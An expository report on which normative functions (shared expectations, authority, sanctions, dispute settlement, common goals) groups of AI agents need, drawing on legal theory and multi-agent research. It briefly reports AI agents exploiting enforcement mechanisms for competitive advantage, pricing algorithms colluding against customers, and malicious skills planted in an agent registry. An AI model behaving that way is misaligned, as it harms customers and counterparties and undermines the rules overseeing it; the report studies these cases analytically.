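# The normative functions a multi-agent AI system needs: shared expectations, authority, sanctions, disputes and common goals

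## What norms are, and why groups of AI agents raise the question

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour, and the members of a group respond in some way when one of them breaks it. Human groups rely on norms for everything from queueing to international trade. They support these norms with bodies and procedures that do particular jobs, such as a court that settles disputes or a registry that records who owns what. These jobs are the group's normative functions. Computer scientists have asked for about thirty years whether artificial agents need such functions too, though mostly about laboratory agents. The question has become practical because AI systems now negotiate and pay on behalf of different people and companies.

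### Agents, principals and two settings

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, often with software tools. Most of the agents discussed here run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result and plans again. The study also uses words like "negotiate" and "collude" for agents, but cautions that these describe patterns of behaviour and don't imply human-like understanding.

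An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Suppose an insurer is the principal of three agents that handle its claims: one reads the forms, one checks the policy and one drafts the reply. The insurer picks the models, writes all the instructions, holds the logs and can switch off any agent. The team may have many rules, but they are the insurer's management decisions, and a dispute between agents is a bug that an engineer fixes by editing the instructions.

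An open system is one in which agents of different principals can enter and leave and no single party controls them all, so nobody can rewrite every agent's instructions or look inside every model. Reid and colleagues distinguish two kinds: federated governance, in which several organisations accept common rules, typically those of a platform or marketplace, and open environments, in which no common framework binds the parties and distrust is the default. On the open internet there may be nobody to complain to about an agent that misbehaves, whereas a marketplace operator can at least exclude it.

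AI agents interact with one another less than the publicity suggests, though more each quarter. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another, and that customer-facing agents mostly had narrow jobs under strict limits. However, consumers' own agents had begun to appear as "users" of those services. The trade press reports more activity. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents are negotiating supplier contracts, and its *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reports that Mastercard has launched a service through which agents complete transactions among themselves. The infrastructure for this is older. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, an open standard that lets agents find and message each other, which Google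 released in April 2025 with more than 50 partners.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* was only partly an open system. For one week the company ran a classified-ads marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, in which AI agents represented both buyer and seller. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with $100 to spend. The agents acted for different people, as in an open system, but one company had set up the market and employed everyone in it, so employees could settle any dispute over a purchase in person.

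### A late delivery

Suppose three firms each run an agent, one for a buyer, one for a seller and one for a carrier. The agents agree on delivery "by Friday". The goods arrive at 00:40 on Saturday in the buyer's time zone, which is 23:40 on Friday in the seller's. The buyer's agent records the delivery as late, and the seller's agent records it as on time.

The agents disagree about what "Friday" meant. More careful observation won't settle this, since they agree on the time and nobody has lied. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, provides a default for such cases in its *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*. A deadline runs on the local time of the party that set it, judged by where that party does business, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. Under this rule, the goods are forty minutes late if the buyer's agent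 set the deadline and twenty minutes early if the seller's agent did.

The default applies only if the firms have accepted the Principles, and someone still has to establish which agent "set" a time that emerged from several rounds of offers. It can also give conflicting results if the sale and the carriage are separate contracts. If the buyer set the time in the first and the seller set it in the second, the same delivery could be late under the sale contract but on time under the carriage contract. Even though no one did anything wrong, the seller would then owe the buyer something and have no claim on the carrier.

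The three agents can all be honest, courteous and competent and still be stuck, because each one's job is to look after a different firm. They could split the difference, but they would still have to decide each firm's share and whose permission they need. If every trio of agents improvises its own answer, no firm can predict what a late lorry will cost it. A more careful contract ("by 23:59 on Friday, buyer's local time") would have prevented this particular quarrel by giving the agents a shared standard. More generally, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) note in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by the components of a system does not always add up to good behaviour by the whole.

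### Norms and their neighbours

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for AI agents, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions rather than physical barriers. In one of its simulated cafés, an agent can leave through either door, but the community penalises anyone who uses the wrong one. The rule is deliberately arbitrary, and it counts as a norm because the group treats using one of the exits as a violation.

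Many regularities in behaviour are not norms. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) borrows an example from research on animals. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, the landscape explains the behaviour and there is no norm of drinking there. The paper proposes three tests that an experimenter can run on any population, including an artificial one. The first is whether behaviour converges. The second is whether the pattern disappears once members can no longer reward or punish each other, although a pattern that outlives its sanctions, as internalised human norms do, still counts if the group once maintained it. The third is whether repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different patterns. A race among trading firms to react ever faster fails the third test, because competition pushes every such market towards the same limit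 and no firm can punish another for being quick.

The third test is stricter than ordinary usage. Every trading community that lasts may punish theft, yet the ban on theft is surely still a norm. The test is a better guide to conventions. A convention is a regularity that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it, where another regularity would have worked as well. Driving on the left is an example. It can start without police, because a driver who alone keeps to the right risks a collision. Once people also start to fine such drivers, the convention is a norm as well.

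Norms can also be harmful. Anagnou and Salge discuss a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to any undercutting with a temporary price war. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. This behavior has features of a norm, including sanctions and an arbitrary element, and it harms customers by making them pay more than they would in a competitive market.

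A rule is a standard that somebody has put into words or code, such as a platform's requirement that sellers answer complaints within 48 hours. A rule that everyone ignores is not a norm, and many norms have never been written down. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that performs one or more normative functions, such as the platform's complaints desk, which keeps working as the staff, sellers and cases change. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) applies the term to the whole surrounding system that informs agents of the rules, tracks who may do what, and determines what happens after an intervention.

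Finally, a sanction is a harm that others impose on an agent because it violated a norm, as when a marketplace suspends a seller for posting false reviews. A crash harms a driver on the wrong side of the road, but it isn't a sanction because nobody imposes it in response to the violation. The mildest responses, such as complaints, are hard to classify. *MoltNet* (2026) examined 60 communities on Moltbook, a social network of AI agents, that had discussed a wave of posts in a fixed machine format but had not been overrun by it. It found complaints in half of them. Whether a complaint harms an agent depends on whether the agent has something at stake. For Anagnou and Salge, an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is under threat.

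### Why trained values and prompts are something else

Two other things, trained values and the prompt, shape what an agent does, and people often call both norms. Trained values are the dispositions that the developer's training has left in the model, and they stay with the model wherever it is used. The prompt is the text the model receives when it runs, including its principal's instructions. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, treat a prompt that instructs an agent to respect privacy and communicate politely as, in effect, a set of social laws.

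Treating a prompt instruction as a norm is reasonable when one owner runs the whole team, since the owner can put the same text into every prompt. In an open system, it confuses a private instruction with a public standard. The buyer's firm may have told its agent to treat anything after midnight as late, but the seller's agent has never seen that instruction and has no reason to accept it. The instruction becomes a norm between them only when both sides recognise it and breaches draw some response. The same words, "do not pass on customer data", can be a trained disposition, a line in a prompt and a marketplace norm at once, and any one of these can fail while the others hold.

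*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) distinguishes training, which shapes a single model's inclinations before anyone uses it, from the rules of a mixed population, which apply to all agents as they act, whoever built them. Ghoroghi regards the two as complements. Good values presumably make violations rarer, but agents still need rules to settle questions such as whose Friday counts as the deadline.

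### Regimentation and enforcement

There are two basic ways to secure compliance with a norm. Regimentation means building the environment so that a forbidden action cannot take place. Enforcement means leaving the action possible and having somebody detect and sanction it. For example, a train station can regiment the purchase of tickets with a turnstile that opens only for ticket holders, or enforce it with an inspector who penalizes passengers without tickets.

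The formal model in *NormGym* makes the difference exact. At each step the agents act, and a transition function T fixes what state the world moves to. A second function w takes the value 1 if an agent's move is permissible under the norm and 0 if it is not. The sanction signal is ω = 1 − w, and the newcomer under test receives

reward = task reward − λω,

where λ is a positive penalty. So the norm leaves T alone and changes only what a move is worth. An agent that gains more than λ by using the wrong door still has a reason to use it. Regimentation would alter T itself: the door would be locked.

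Making a forbidden action impossible, known as regimentation, is often safer than relying on enforcement when the action takes place inside software. A payment system can block any payment that lacks two approvals. Regimentation is less reliable for norms about the physical world. Ghoroghi gives the invented example of an office building where occupied rooms must never exceed 28 degrees Celsius. An agent proposes to save power by reducing the cooling. A checking system predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees, adds its error margin of 1.2 to get 28.7, and rejects the plan. It approves a gentler plan with a predicted peak of 26.7, which comes to 27.9 with the margin. The check stops the first command from being executed, but a room could still overheat, because the prediction holds only with a stated confidence and a disturbance that the model leaves out can push the temperature over the limit. Regimentation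 of the command therefore needs to be backed by enforcement. Ghoroghi asks for a safe standing plan that the building can fall back on after a refusal, and for monitoring after an approval, with an audit if the limit is breached.

The same applies to the delivery. Software can withhold payment until a delivery record exists, but it can't prevent traffic from delaying a lorry. A norm about when goods arrive therefore has to allow for violations and provide for someone to deal with them.

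Preventing violations may also be unwise, even where it is possible. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue that a norm's importance becomes clear when someone decides to break it. People accept that a man will speed to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth, but a car that physically could not exceed the limit would prevent this justified violation along with the unjustified ones. Enforcement leaves room for such exceptions, but someone must detect violations and judge them. Enforcement can also be abused. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms for competitive advantage without being instructed to.

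### Norms as formulas and norms as text

Classical multi-agent research, the work on interacting software agents that predates language models, expressed norms in deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F). In the notation of *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), O(p | q) is an obligation to bring about p when q holds. An agent violates it if the recorded facts imply q and do not imply p, unless another norm creates an exception. For example, q could be "the seller accepted the order" and p "the goods arrived by Friday". The formula alone doesn't determine whether arrival at 00:40 counts as arrival by Friday. That requires a constitutive norm, which defines what counts as what, such as "arrival before midnight at a named place counts as arrival by Friday".

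Writing norms as logical formulas let a designer prove that certain bad states would never occur if the agents kept to the rules, as Bădică and colleagues explain. But people had to translate each norm into logic by hand, a step that language models make unnecessary, as *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) points out. A language-model agent reads "respect users' privacy" as it stands and applies it to cases that no programmer listed, but nobody can inspect what the model takes "privacy" to cover. Dignum and Dignum conclude that duties, roles and institutions still need explicit representation, because without it nobody can ensure consistent behaviour or assign responsibility. They also doubt that models can learn the logic of justified violations from data in which violations are rare and varied. Written rules can work well in a narrow setting. In Abdullah X's simulations,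 a detailed written rule and a guard that blocked forbidden actions each ended with no violations in 384 episodes, though a single planning agent made all the choices. Agents with different owners may interpret the same rule differently, and improving how well each agent reads does not settle whose interpretation binds the others.

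## Lists of the functions that any rule-governed group must fulfil

A group with written rules still needs someone to perform several functions, such as deciding whose interpretation of a rule binds everyone. Legal scholars and social theorists have listed these functions for human groups of every size, from a married couple to a nation. Four of the lists are useful for thinking about AI agents. The shortest has two items and the longest, in its most detailed form, has sixty-four. Much of the difference in length comes from what each theorist assumes about the group's members.

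### Repairing trouble and preventing it

The American law professor Karl Llewellyn (1940), in *The Normative, the Legal, and the Law-Jobs*, held that every group, even a group of two, has certain "law-jobs" to do. The easiest to observe is settling trouble cases, which are offences, grievances and disputes that have already broken out. He compared this to garage repairs on the group's general order. Most groups can survive any single quarrel, but unsettled quarrels accumulate.

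Channelling prevents trouble by steering people's conduct and expectations before they conflict. It also covers changes in expectations, as when somebody marries, takes office or signs a contract. When the buyer's, seller's and carrier's agents disagreed about "Friday", ruling on the forty minutes was a trouble case, whereas a standard clause that names a time zone is channelling. The two jobs help each other, since the next buyer can learn from a ruling about one late lorry what to put in the contract.

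Llewellyn called the job of settling in advance who may decide, by what procedure and within what limits "the say". If the seller's agent grants the carrier an extra day, the buyer needs to know whether that agent had the power to do so, whether or not the extra day was reasonable. The last job is to give the group as a whole a direction and the incentive to keep going, and it is the vaguest. Llewellyn admitted that religion, education and economic organisation do much of the same work, and it is hard to say what this job would involve for three firms that share only one shipment.

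To these four he added "juristic method", the craft of using legal tools for these purposes and keeping the tools and the staff fit for them. Institutions tend to become rigid or to start serving the people who run them. For example, a complaints desk may still dispose of cases but do it badly, by rejecting every claim with a misspelt order number.

The minimum standard for each law-job is that the group survives, but a group can also do the job faster, more fairly or with fewer resources. The minimum is so low that a group meets it for disputes even if "what Big Fist wants, he gets". A population of agents could therefore do all of the law-jobs and still be a tyranny.

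Llewellyn began the analysis in 1927, and a later version guided the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel's fieldwork among the Comanche, Shoshone and Cheyenne in the 1930s. Llewellyn joined part of the Cheyenne work, and the two men published *The Cheyenne Way* in 1941. They concentrated on what people had done when something went wrong. *E. Adamson Hoebel and the Anthropology of Law* (1973) credits the book with opening a new era in the study of law and culture, and Gluckman, in *Limitations of the Case-Method in the Study of Tribal Law*, honours Hoebel for insisting that researchers record such cases. The method would suit AI agents, because their logs can preserve every step of a dispute. However, the fieldwork is weak evidence that the list is universal. The researchers arrived with the list and found people doing the jobs on it, but they couldn't observe what happens to a society that stops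 doing one of them.

### What rules of conduct leave unsettled

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a group that has only primary rules, which tell members what they must or must not do, and has no legislature, courts or officials. Hart thought that a small community could live this way if kinship and shared beliefs held it together and its surroundings rarely changed. In other conditions the arrangement has three defects, and Hart proposed to remedy each with a secondary rule, a rule about rules.

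One defect is uncertainty. Members who disagree about whether something is a rule, or what it covers, have no text or official to consult. A rule of recognition gives them a test for identifying the rules, such as "our rules are the ones on this monument". Another defect is rigidity, because rules change only as habits slowly form and fade. Rules of change give somebody the power to make and repeal rules, and they also let private individuals alter their own obligations through contracts and wills. The remaining defect is inefficiency. If nobody can finally establish whether a member broke a rule, disputes drag on, and members who punish offenders themselves may start feuds. Rules of adjudication determine who decides whether a rule was broken and what procedure they follow.

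A marketplace for agents could adopt all three remedies by stating that the binding rules are those on the operator's published page, that the operator may amend them with thirty days' notice, and that its complaints desk decides whether a rule has been broken. The rule of recognition, which is the test for what counts as a rule, is especially useful to language-model agents. Without it, an agent that receives a message announcing a new refund policy can judge only whether the message sounds official. Publishing the page does not by itself make it authoritative. In Hart's view, a rule of recognition exists only because officials use it in practice and regard it as the right standard.

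Hart's argument shows what a large or changing group gains from secondary rules, not that every group collapses without them. Rigidity may also be different among software agents, which might drift to a new convention in an afternoon, whereas a village's customs can take years to shift. However, a group whose conventions change quickly may still have no way to drop one that is harming it, so it would need rules of change to control its conventions, even if it didn't need them to change quickly.

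### Checking an agent ecosystem against sixty-four questions

From the 1950s onwards, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons developed a list of four functions that any social system must perform to remain viable. It must obtain and distribute resources (adaptation), set collective aims and mobilise people to pursue them (goal attainment), coordinate its members and manage their conflicts (integration), and preserve and pass on its values (latency, or pattern maintenance). Courts and legislatures perform only some of these functions. In an agent marketplace, rough examples of the four, in order, would be a payment service, a governing board, a complaints desk and a scheme that certifies new agents.

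Parsons then divided each of the four areas by the same four functions, which makes sixteen cells. The economy, for instance, needs its own investment, production, innovation and lasting commitments. *Governance by Design* uses the cells to audit the ecosystem around OpenClaw, open-source software that people use to run their own agents. The ecosystem includes the social network Moltbook and a registry where agents can get new skills. Anbang Ruan, who wrote the paper, works for the NetX Foundation, which is active in this field, and the paper ends with a roadmap of institutions to build.

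Ruan asked four yes-or-no questions about each cell: whether it has technical infrastructure, whether it has mechanisms that actually operate, whether it coordinates with other cells, and whether it rests on written values or principles. A "yes" required public evidence of a specification or dedicated infrastructure, of actual use, and of a purpose specific to governance. The evidence came from a survey of more than fifty projects, as of March 2026. Two trained researchers independently scored all 64 items, and their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

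Only 12 of the 64 items (19%) received a "yes". Nine of these were for infrastructure and three were for working mechanisms. No cell coordinated with another, and none was based on codified principles. The economic cells had the most "yes" answers, with 5 of 16, and the cells for preserving values had the fewest, with 1 of 16.

The 19% figure is shaky. It falls to 17% under a stricter reading of borderline cases and rises to 30% under a more generous one. The abstract describes it as the most that the evidence supports, but the methods section calls it a lower bound. The legislative cell scores 0 out of 4 in a worked example and 1 out of 4 in the results. Ruan acknowledges that the zero for coordination is partly a product of the method, because informal cooperation between projects leaves few public documents. The broad pattern is more trustworthy. OpenClaw's builders have produced plenty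 of payment and identity tools but few working institutions.

High agreement between the raters shows that two people can apply the checklist in the same way, not that a group needs everything on it. OpenClaw casts some doubt on that need, since by the paper's estimate more than two million people were using it each month while most of the boxes were empty. Ruan calls the scheme a heuristic, not a testable claim, but also says that an ecosystem that sustained cooperation and human alignment with fewer than eight cells filled would count against the need for all sixteen. OpenClaw has at least one "yes" in nine cells.

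Two incidents in the audit relate to particular functions. In the first, an attacker placed 1,184 malicious skills in the registry, and OpenClaw responded with virus scanning and a switch that hides suspect skills. The attacker lost no money or standing, and the lack of any way to identify and penalise publishers plausibly mattered. In the second, Moltbook left a database unsecured and exposed 1.5 million agent credentials. *Governance by Design* stresses that the affected agents had nowhere to appeal, but a court for agents would not have secured the database, and the people behind the agents could presumably still go to ordinary courts.

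### The least a group can get by with

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) presents a mathematical model with far fewer parts. It has no police and no court that can enforce a judgment. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, each of whom pays a price P in advance for goods worth V. From time to time the seller can save a cost c by skimping on one buyer's order, which makes the goods worthless to that buyer. The buyers don't care about each other, and they can punish the seller only by not buying for a while.

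Each buyer has a private view of what counts as skimping. A buyer who has switched to just-in-time production, for example, judges a late delivery differently than buyers with full warehouses do. The seller can't predict what will offend this buyer, and other buyers can't tell whether its complaints are reasonable.

One buyer's boycott may also be too weak. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a trader gives to income one period later. A one-period boycott by both buyers deters skimping if

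c < 2δ(P − c).

A boycott by one buyer causes the seller only half the loss shown on the right-hand side. Suppose P is 10, c is 6 and δ is 0.9. Skimping saves the seller 6, a single boycott costs it 3.6, and a joint boycott costs it 7.2. Only the joint boycott makes skimping unprofitable, so the buyers need to agree on what triggers it.

Hadfield and Weingast solve this with an institution that has no power to punish. It publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not, as a merchants' guild, a council of elders or a body of case law might. Each buyer then boycotts a seller whose conduct the institution classifies as wrongful, even if the wrong was done to the other buyer.

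Why would a buyer give up a purchase over somebody else's loss? Let θ be the chance in each period that the seller can skimp in a way this buyer considers wrongful, and let r be the share of those cases that the public classification also calls wrongful. If a boycott now would secure deterrence from then on, it pays when

(1 − θ)V − P ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × rθV.

The left side is the expected profit the buyer gives up by not purchasing. The right side is the value of the future wrongs the boycott prevents. With V at 15, θ at 0.2 and the earlier figures, the buyer gives up 2 and gains 27r, so the classification has to match the buyer's own view in only about 7% of cases. The required match rate is higher if the buyer doubts that the other buyer will join. If δ is 0.3, the gain shrinks to about 1.3r, and even a perfect match would not make the boycott worthwhile. A buyer's agent that expects to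 leave the market soon is in roughly this position.

The model also explains why a buyer would carry out the threat to boycott after the harm is done. A buyer who skips a boycott signals that the shared classification no longer serves them, so everyone stops expecting boycotts and the seller can skimp. The incentive to avoid this is strong when there are two buyers and each is indispensable. It would probably be weaker in a market of thousands, because hardly anyone would notice one buyer's absence.

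Hadfield and Weingast derive several familiar legal virtues from the buyers' self-interest alone. The classifications have to be general, stable and public, because otherwise a buyer can't predict whether it will benefit from supporting them. But the institution only has to protect those whose help is needed to punish the seller. If an elite can do this without the peasants' help, the institution can ignore wrongs done to peasants.

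The model needs only two functions, a shared classification and an incentive to punish, partly because its assumptions make others unnecessary. It assumes that traders live forever under known identities, that everyone can see what the seller delivered, and that nobody uses a boycott to ruin an honest rival. Ye and Steinhardt, however, found AI agents exploiting enforcement in much that way. The result also shows only that such an order can persist once traders believe in it, and doesn't explain how one starts. In an open system of AI agents, somebody has to supply the reliable identities and the evidence that the model assumes.

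### Seven functions to examine

The four accounts overlap more than their vocabularies suggest. The table sorts them under seven functions.

| Function | Llewellyn | Hart | Parsons's scheme in *Governance by Design* | Hadfield and Weingast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared expectations | Channelling | Primary rules, and a rule of recognition to identify them | Latency: passing norms on to new agents | Public classification of conduct |
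| Authority | The say | Rules that confer powers | Goal attainment: a constitution and an executive | One recognised source of classifications |
| Identity and responsibility | Presupposes known members | Presupposes known members | Integration: membership and credentials | Presupposes lasting, known traders |
| Sanctions | The "teeth" that any legal order has | Social pressure, later official penalties | Integration: graduated penalties | Joint boycott |
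| Disputes | Trouble cases | Rules of adjudication | Integration: rulings and appeals | Rulings on conduct, with the facts visible to all |
| Shared goals | Direction and incentive | No counterpart | Goal attainment: collective aims | No counterpart |
| Making and changing rules | Rechannelling and the upkeep of legal tools | Rules of change | Goal attainment: a legislature | Deliberate revision of the classification |

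Five of the functions appear in every column in some form. Identity is explicit only in Parsons's scheme, probably because the other theorists were thinking of people, who can't easily become somebody else. It belongs on a list for AI agents because an owner can start a second copy of an agent under a new name. Shared goals are the most doubtful entry, because the buyers in the model maintain order with no common aim beyond deterring the seller.

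This report omits some items from the original lists. Any agent population needs computing power and money, but supplying them is not a job for norms, and rules about who pays for what fall under expectations and authority. Llewellyn's juristic method describes how well a group does all of the jobs, so it is not a separate job. Parsons's preservation of values becomes two functions. A group has to teach newcomers what it expects, as when an agent in Li and colleagues' simulated café must learn which door to use, and it has to control how its rules change.

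### From a useful job to a necessary institution

A list of functions becomes an argument for building institutions only with some further premises. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The agents differ in their interests or information, so some of their dealings will go wrong.
2. If nothing does a certain job, such as settling disputes, these failures will prevent some result, such as reliable trade.
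3. Somebody has good reason to want that result.
4. Therefore, something has to do the job.
5. In this group, only a norm or an institution can do it.
6. Therefore, the group needs a norm or an institution for it.

Llewellyn remarked that the law-jobs, stated in general terms, sound like the tautology that a group has to be a group. If "group" means a set of agents whose disputes get settled, a group must settle its disputes by definition. To be testable, the premise about failure has to name a result that can be measured separately, such as the number of completed trades or the money lost to fraud.

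The claim that only a particular institution can serve a function is often the weakest step in the argument. Robert Merton, an American sociologist, argued in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949) that quite different arrangements, which he called functional equivalents, can serve the same function. One example was the American political machine, whose bosses gave poor and immigrant voters help that official agencies failed to provide. Llewellyn had similarly found, when he surveyed contracts, that they did a good deal of governing, but that property, associations, industrial technology and accounting did much of the governing that people credited to contracts. He recommended that when an official rule is not working, people find out what is working in its place.

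Agents have many such substitutes. A buyer's agent that can switch sellers at no cost may not need a complaints procedure for small orders. Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive, can replace some penalties because a seller that sends nothing isn't paid. However, a substitute may still need the function it is meant to replace. For example, an escrow service that pays only for punctual deliveries has to determine whether a delivery at 00:40 on Saturday was punctual.

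Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, objected to a different inference, from an institution's benefits to the reason it exists. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he argued that an unintended benefit explains an institution only if the benefit in turn helps keep the institution going. Suppose a marketplace requires deposits from sellers and has little fraud. The deposits may deter fraud even if the operator introduced them to earn interest. In that case, explaining them by their effect on fraud would require evidence of a mechanism, for example that marketplaces without deposits lost their traders and closed. If the operator introduced them to stop fraud, that intention explains them, whether or not they work.

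So if agents on some platform follow a rule, that is poor evidence that they needed it. A need also doesn't ensure that anyone will meet it. *Governance by Design* reports that dozens of independent teams have built wallets, payment protocols and job markets for agents, but none of the agent tools it surveyed provides judicial interpretation or continuous monitoring of values. Ruan's explanation is that building a court or a constitution earns no direct revenue. Elster's point applies here too, because a court's usefulness to the whole population gives no single developer a reason to pay for one.

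The premise that somebody wants the result doesn't specify who. Critics have long accused Parsons and his followers of assuming that members want their society to hold together. Ruan concedes that this assumption fails for agents that deceive whenever it benefits them, but replies that the scheme specifies what to build and doesn't predict that agents will comply. This reply keeps the checklist usable, but builders still have the harder problem of making each institution work even when members want to defeat it.

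The other accounts depend less on goodwill. Llewellyn expected some members of every group to use its institutions for their own ends, and Hadfield and Weingast assume self-interest throughout. Even on these accounts, a group can meet its own needs at other people's expense. The pricing algorithms that punished undercutting held their cartel together very well, to the detriment of their customers. Adding functions one at a time can also do harm. *Governance by Design* warns that membership rules without a judicial body could exclude agents and leave them no way to contest the decision.

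### A test in three parts

These objections suggest three questions to ask about a function before calling it necessary.

1. What fails without it, and for whom? The best evidence compares the same population with and without the function and measures a result that is separate from the function itself.
2. What could replace it? Candidates include a technical barrier, a better contract, the freedom to deal with someone else, and human institutions that already exist.
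3. In which kind of system does the answer hold? A team with one owner, a marketplace with an operator and an open environment may each give a different one.

If nobody ruled on late deliveries, firms would presumably raise their prices or keep agents away from urgent orders. A clause that names the time zone would make most rulings unnecessary, except where the delivery record itself is in doubt. If one company owned all three agents, nobody would need a judge. In a marketplace, the operator could give a ruling. On the open internet, the firms would need to have chosen an arbitrator before the lorry set out.

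The functions a group needs depend on its members as well as its setting. Hart observed that if humans were as safe from one another as animals with hard shells, the most obvious reason for rules against violence would disappear. AI agents differ from people in other relevant ways. An owner can copy an agent, restore it from a backup or bring it back under another name, so a suspension that would ruin a human trader might delay the agent's owner by only a few minutes.

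## Shared expectations: conventions that are designed and conventions that emerge

Before a marketplace can penalise a late delivery or settle a dispute over one, its agents need a shared understanding of what "late" means. A designer can set a rule before the agents start work, the agents can develop a habit as they deal with one another, or two parties can write down what each owes the other. These routes differ in how much effort they take, how fast they work and who chooses the rule.

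### What agents expect, and what they think others expect of them

The American philosopher David Lewis introduced the idea of a convention as an arbitrary regularity that rests on mutual expectations. In *Convention* (1969), he also required that each person prefer to conform as long as the others do, and that all this be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A practice of reading delivery deadlines in the buyer's time zone would qualify, since using the seller's time zone would have worked equally well.

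Human contracts often follow conventions. Anagnou and Salge cite the economist Peyton Young on sharecropping, in which a labourer farms a landowner's field in return for part of the harvest. In more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. Landowners and labourers want different splits, but presumably each would rather accept the local terms than go without a deal.

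In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. A seller's agent may expect most buyers to pay three days late without believing that anyone approves of it. Empirical expectations are enough to sustain a pure convention, because an agent that knows everyone else uses Paris time only hurts itself by using London time. For Bicchieri, a social norm needs both kinds of expectation, because people follow it only if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should.

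The normative kind matters most where breaking the rule is profitable. Suppose two firms can each share delivery data or withhold it. Each earns 1 if both share and −2 if both withhold. If only one shares, it earns −3 and the other earns 3. Withholding earns more whatever the other firm does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that firms that share also impose a penalty of 3 on any partner that withholds. Withholding from a sharer then earns 0, less than the 1 from sharing, but if both firms withhold, neither gains by switching alone. Both sharing and both withholding are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. Anagnou and Salge credit Bicchieri with the general point that a norm can turn a dilemma into a coordination problem.

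Language models seem to respond to normative expectations as well as empirical ones. In a 2026 experiment by Bito and colleagues, described by Anagnou and Salge, models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer, after hearing their peers argue for the other option. Five of the six models gave in to the group more often when the ballot carried their name, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would keep working with the same colleagues. Because the peers were simulated, the experiment shows that models adjust to reactions they anticipate, but it doesn't show that a group of models would sustain a norm.

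### A game with two time zones

Suppose a buyer's agent in Paris and a seller's agent in London must each record a deadline in one of the two cities' time zones, and they can't communicate. Each earns 1 if the records match and 0 if they don't. If both choose at random, two of the four equally likely combinations match, so each agent earns 0.5 on average. If each expects the other to use Paris time, both will use it and earn 1 on every deal, and a convention of using London time would work equally well.

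In a larger market, an agent meets a random partner each time. Let x be the share of agents that use London time. An agent that uses London time earns x on average, and one that uses Paris time earns 1 − x, so switching from Paris to London pays once

x > 1/2.

Suppose 90% of the market uses Paris time. An agent that switches alone lowers its average from 0.9 to 0.1, so no agent switches alone.

This holds even if the other convention is better. If matching on London time were worth 1.5, because it suited everyone's software, agents would gain by switching once 1.5x exceeded 1 − x, that is, once x passed 40%. The lone switcher in a Paris-time market would still earn only 0.15. In the original game, a switching cost of 0.2 per deal would raise the threshold from 50% to 60%. A market can therefore stay on a poor convention indefinitely, even though every member would gain if all switched together.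 Announcing that everyone will change on the same day can solve this, provided the agents believe that the others will act on the announcement.

### Rules fixed before the agents start

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, describe how to design conventions for mobile robots. They considered a plan to fill a Stanford building with a hundred or so robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could foresee every encounter, and the robots might spend most of their time negotiating if they did so whenever two were about to collide. A rule that every robot keeps to the right prevents head-on collisions without a supervisor or negotiation. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a rule a social law. It limits every programmer's options but lets each programmer rely on what the other robots will do.

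A social law can be too strict. Shoham and Tennenholtz give one for robots that move on a square grid and can't sense one another. It sends them all round a single loop through every point. The robots never collide, but on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 a robot may need about a million steps to reach a point next door. Their better law requires robots that can see their immediate neighbours. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and adds rules for the blocks between the streets. If a trip would take t steps on an empty grid of width n, the law guarantees a time of about t + 2n, as long as there are few robots relative to the width. On the 1,000 by 1,000 grid, a trip of 1,000 steps would then take roughly 3,000.

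They also asked whether a computer could find such laws by itself. In their general model, a law forbids certain actions in certain states. It is useful if an agent can get from any important state to any other by some permitted plan, whatever the other agents do. Finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof builds cases in which each step of a journey offers a few actions, and each action works only if the law forbids its opposite. A ban that makes one step possible can make another impossible, so the designer has to find a set of bans that makes every step possible.

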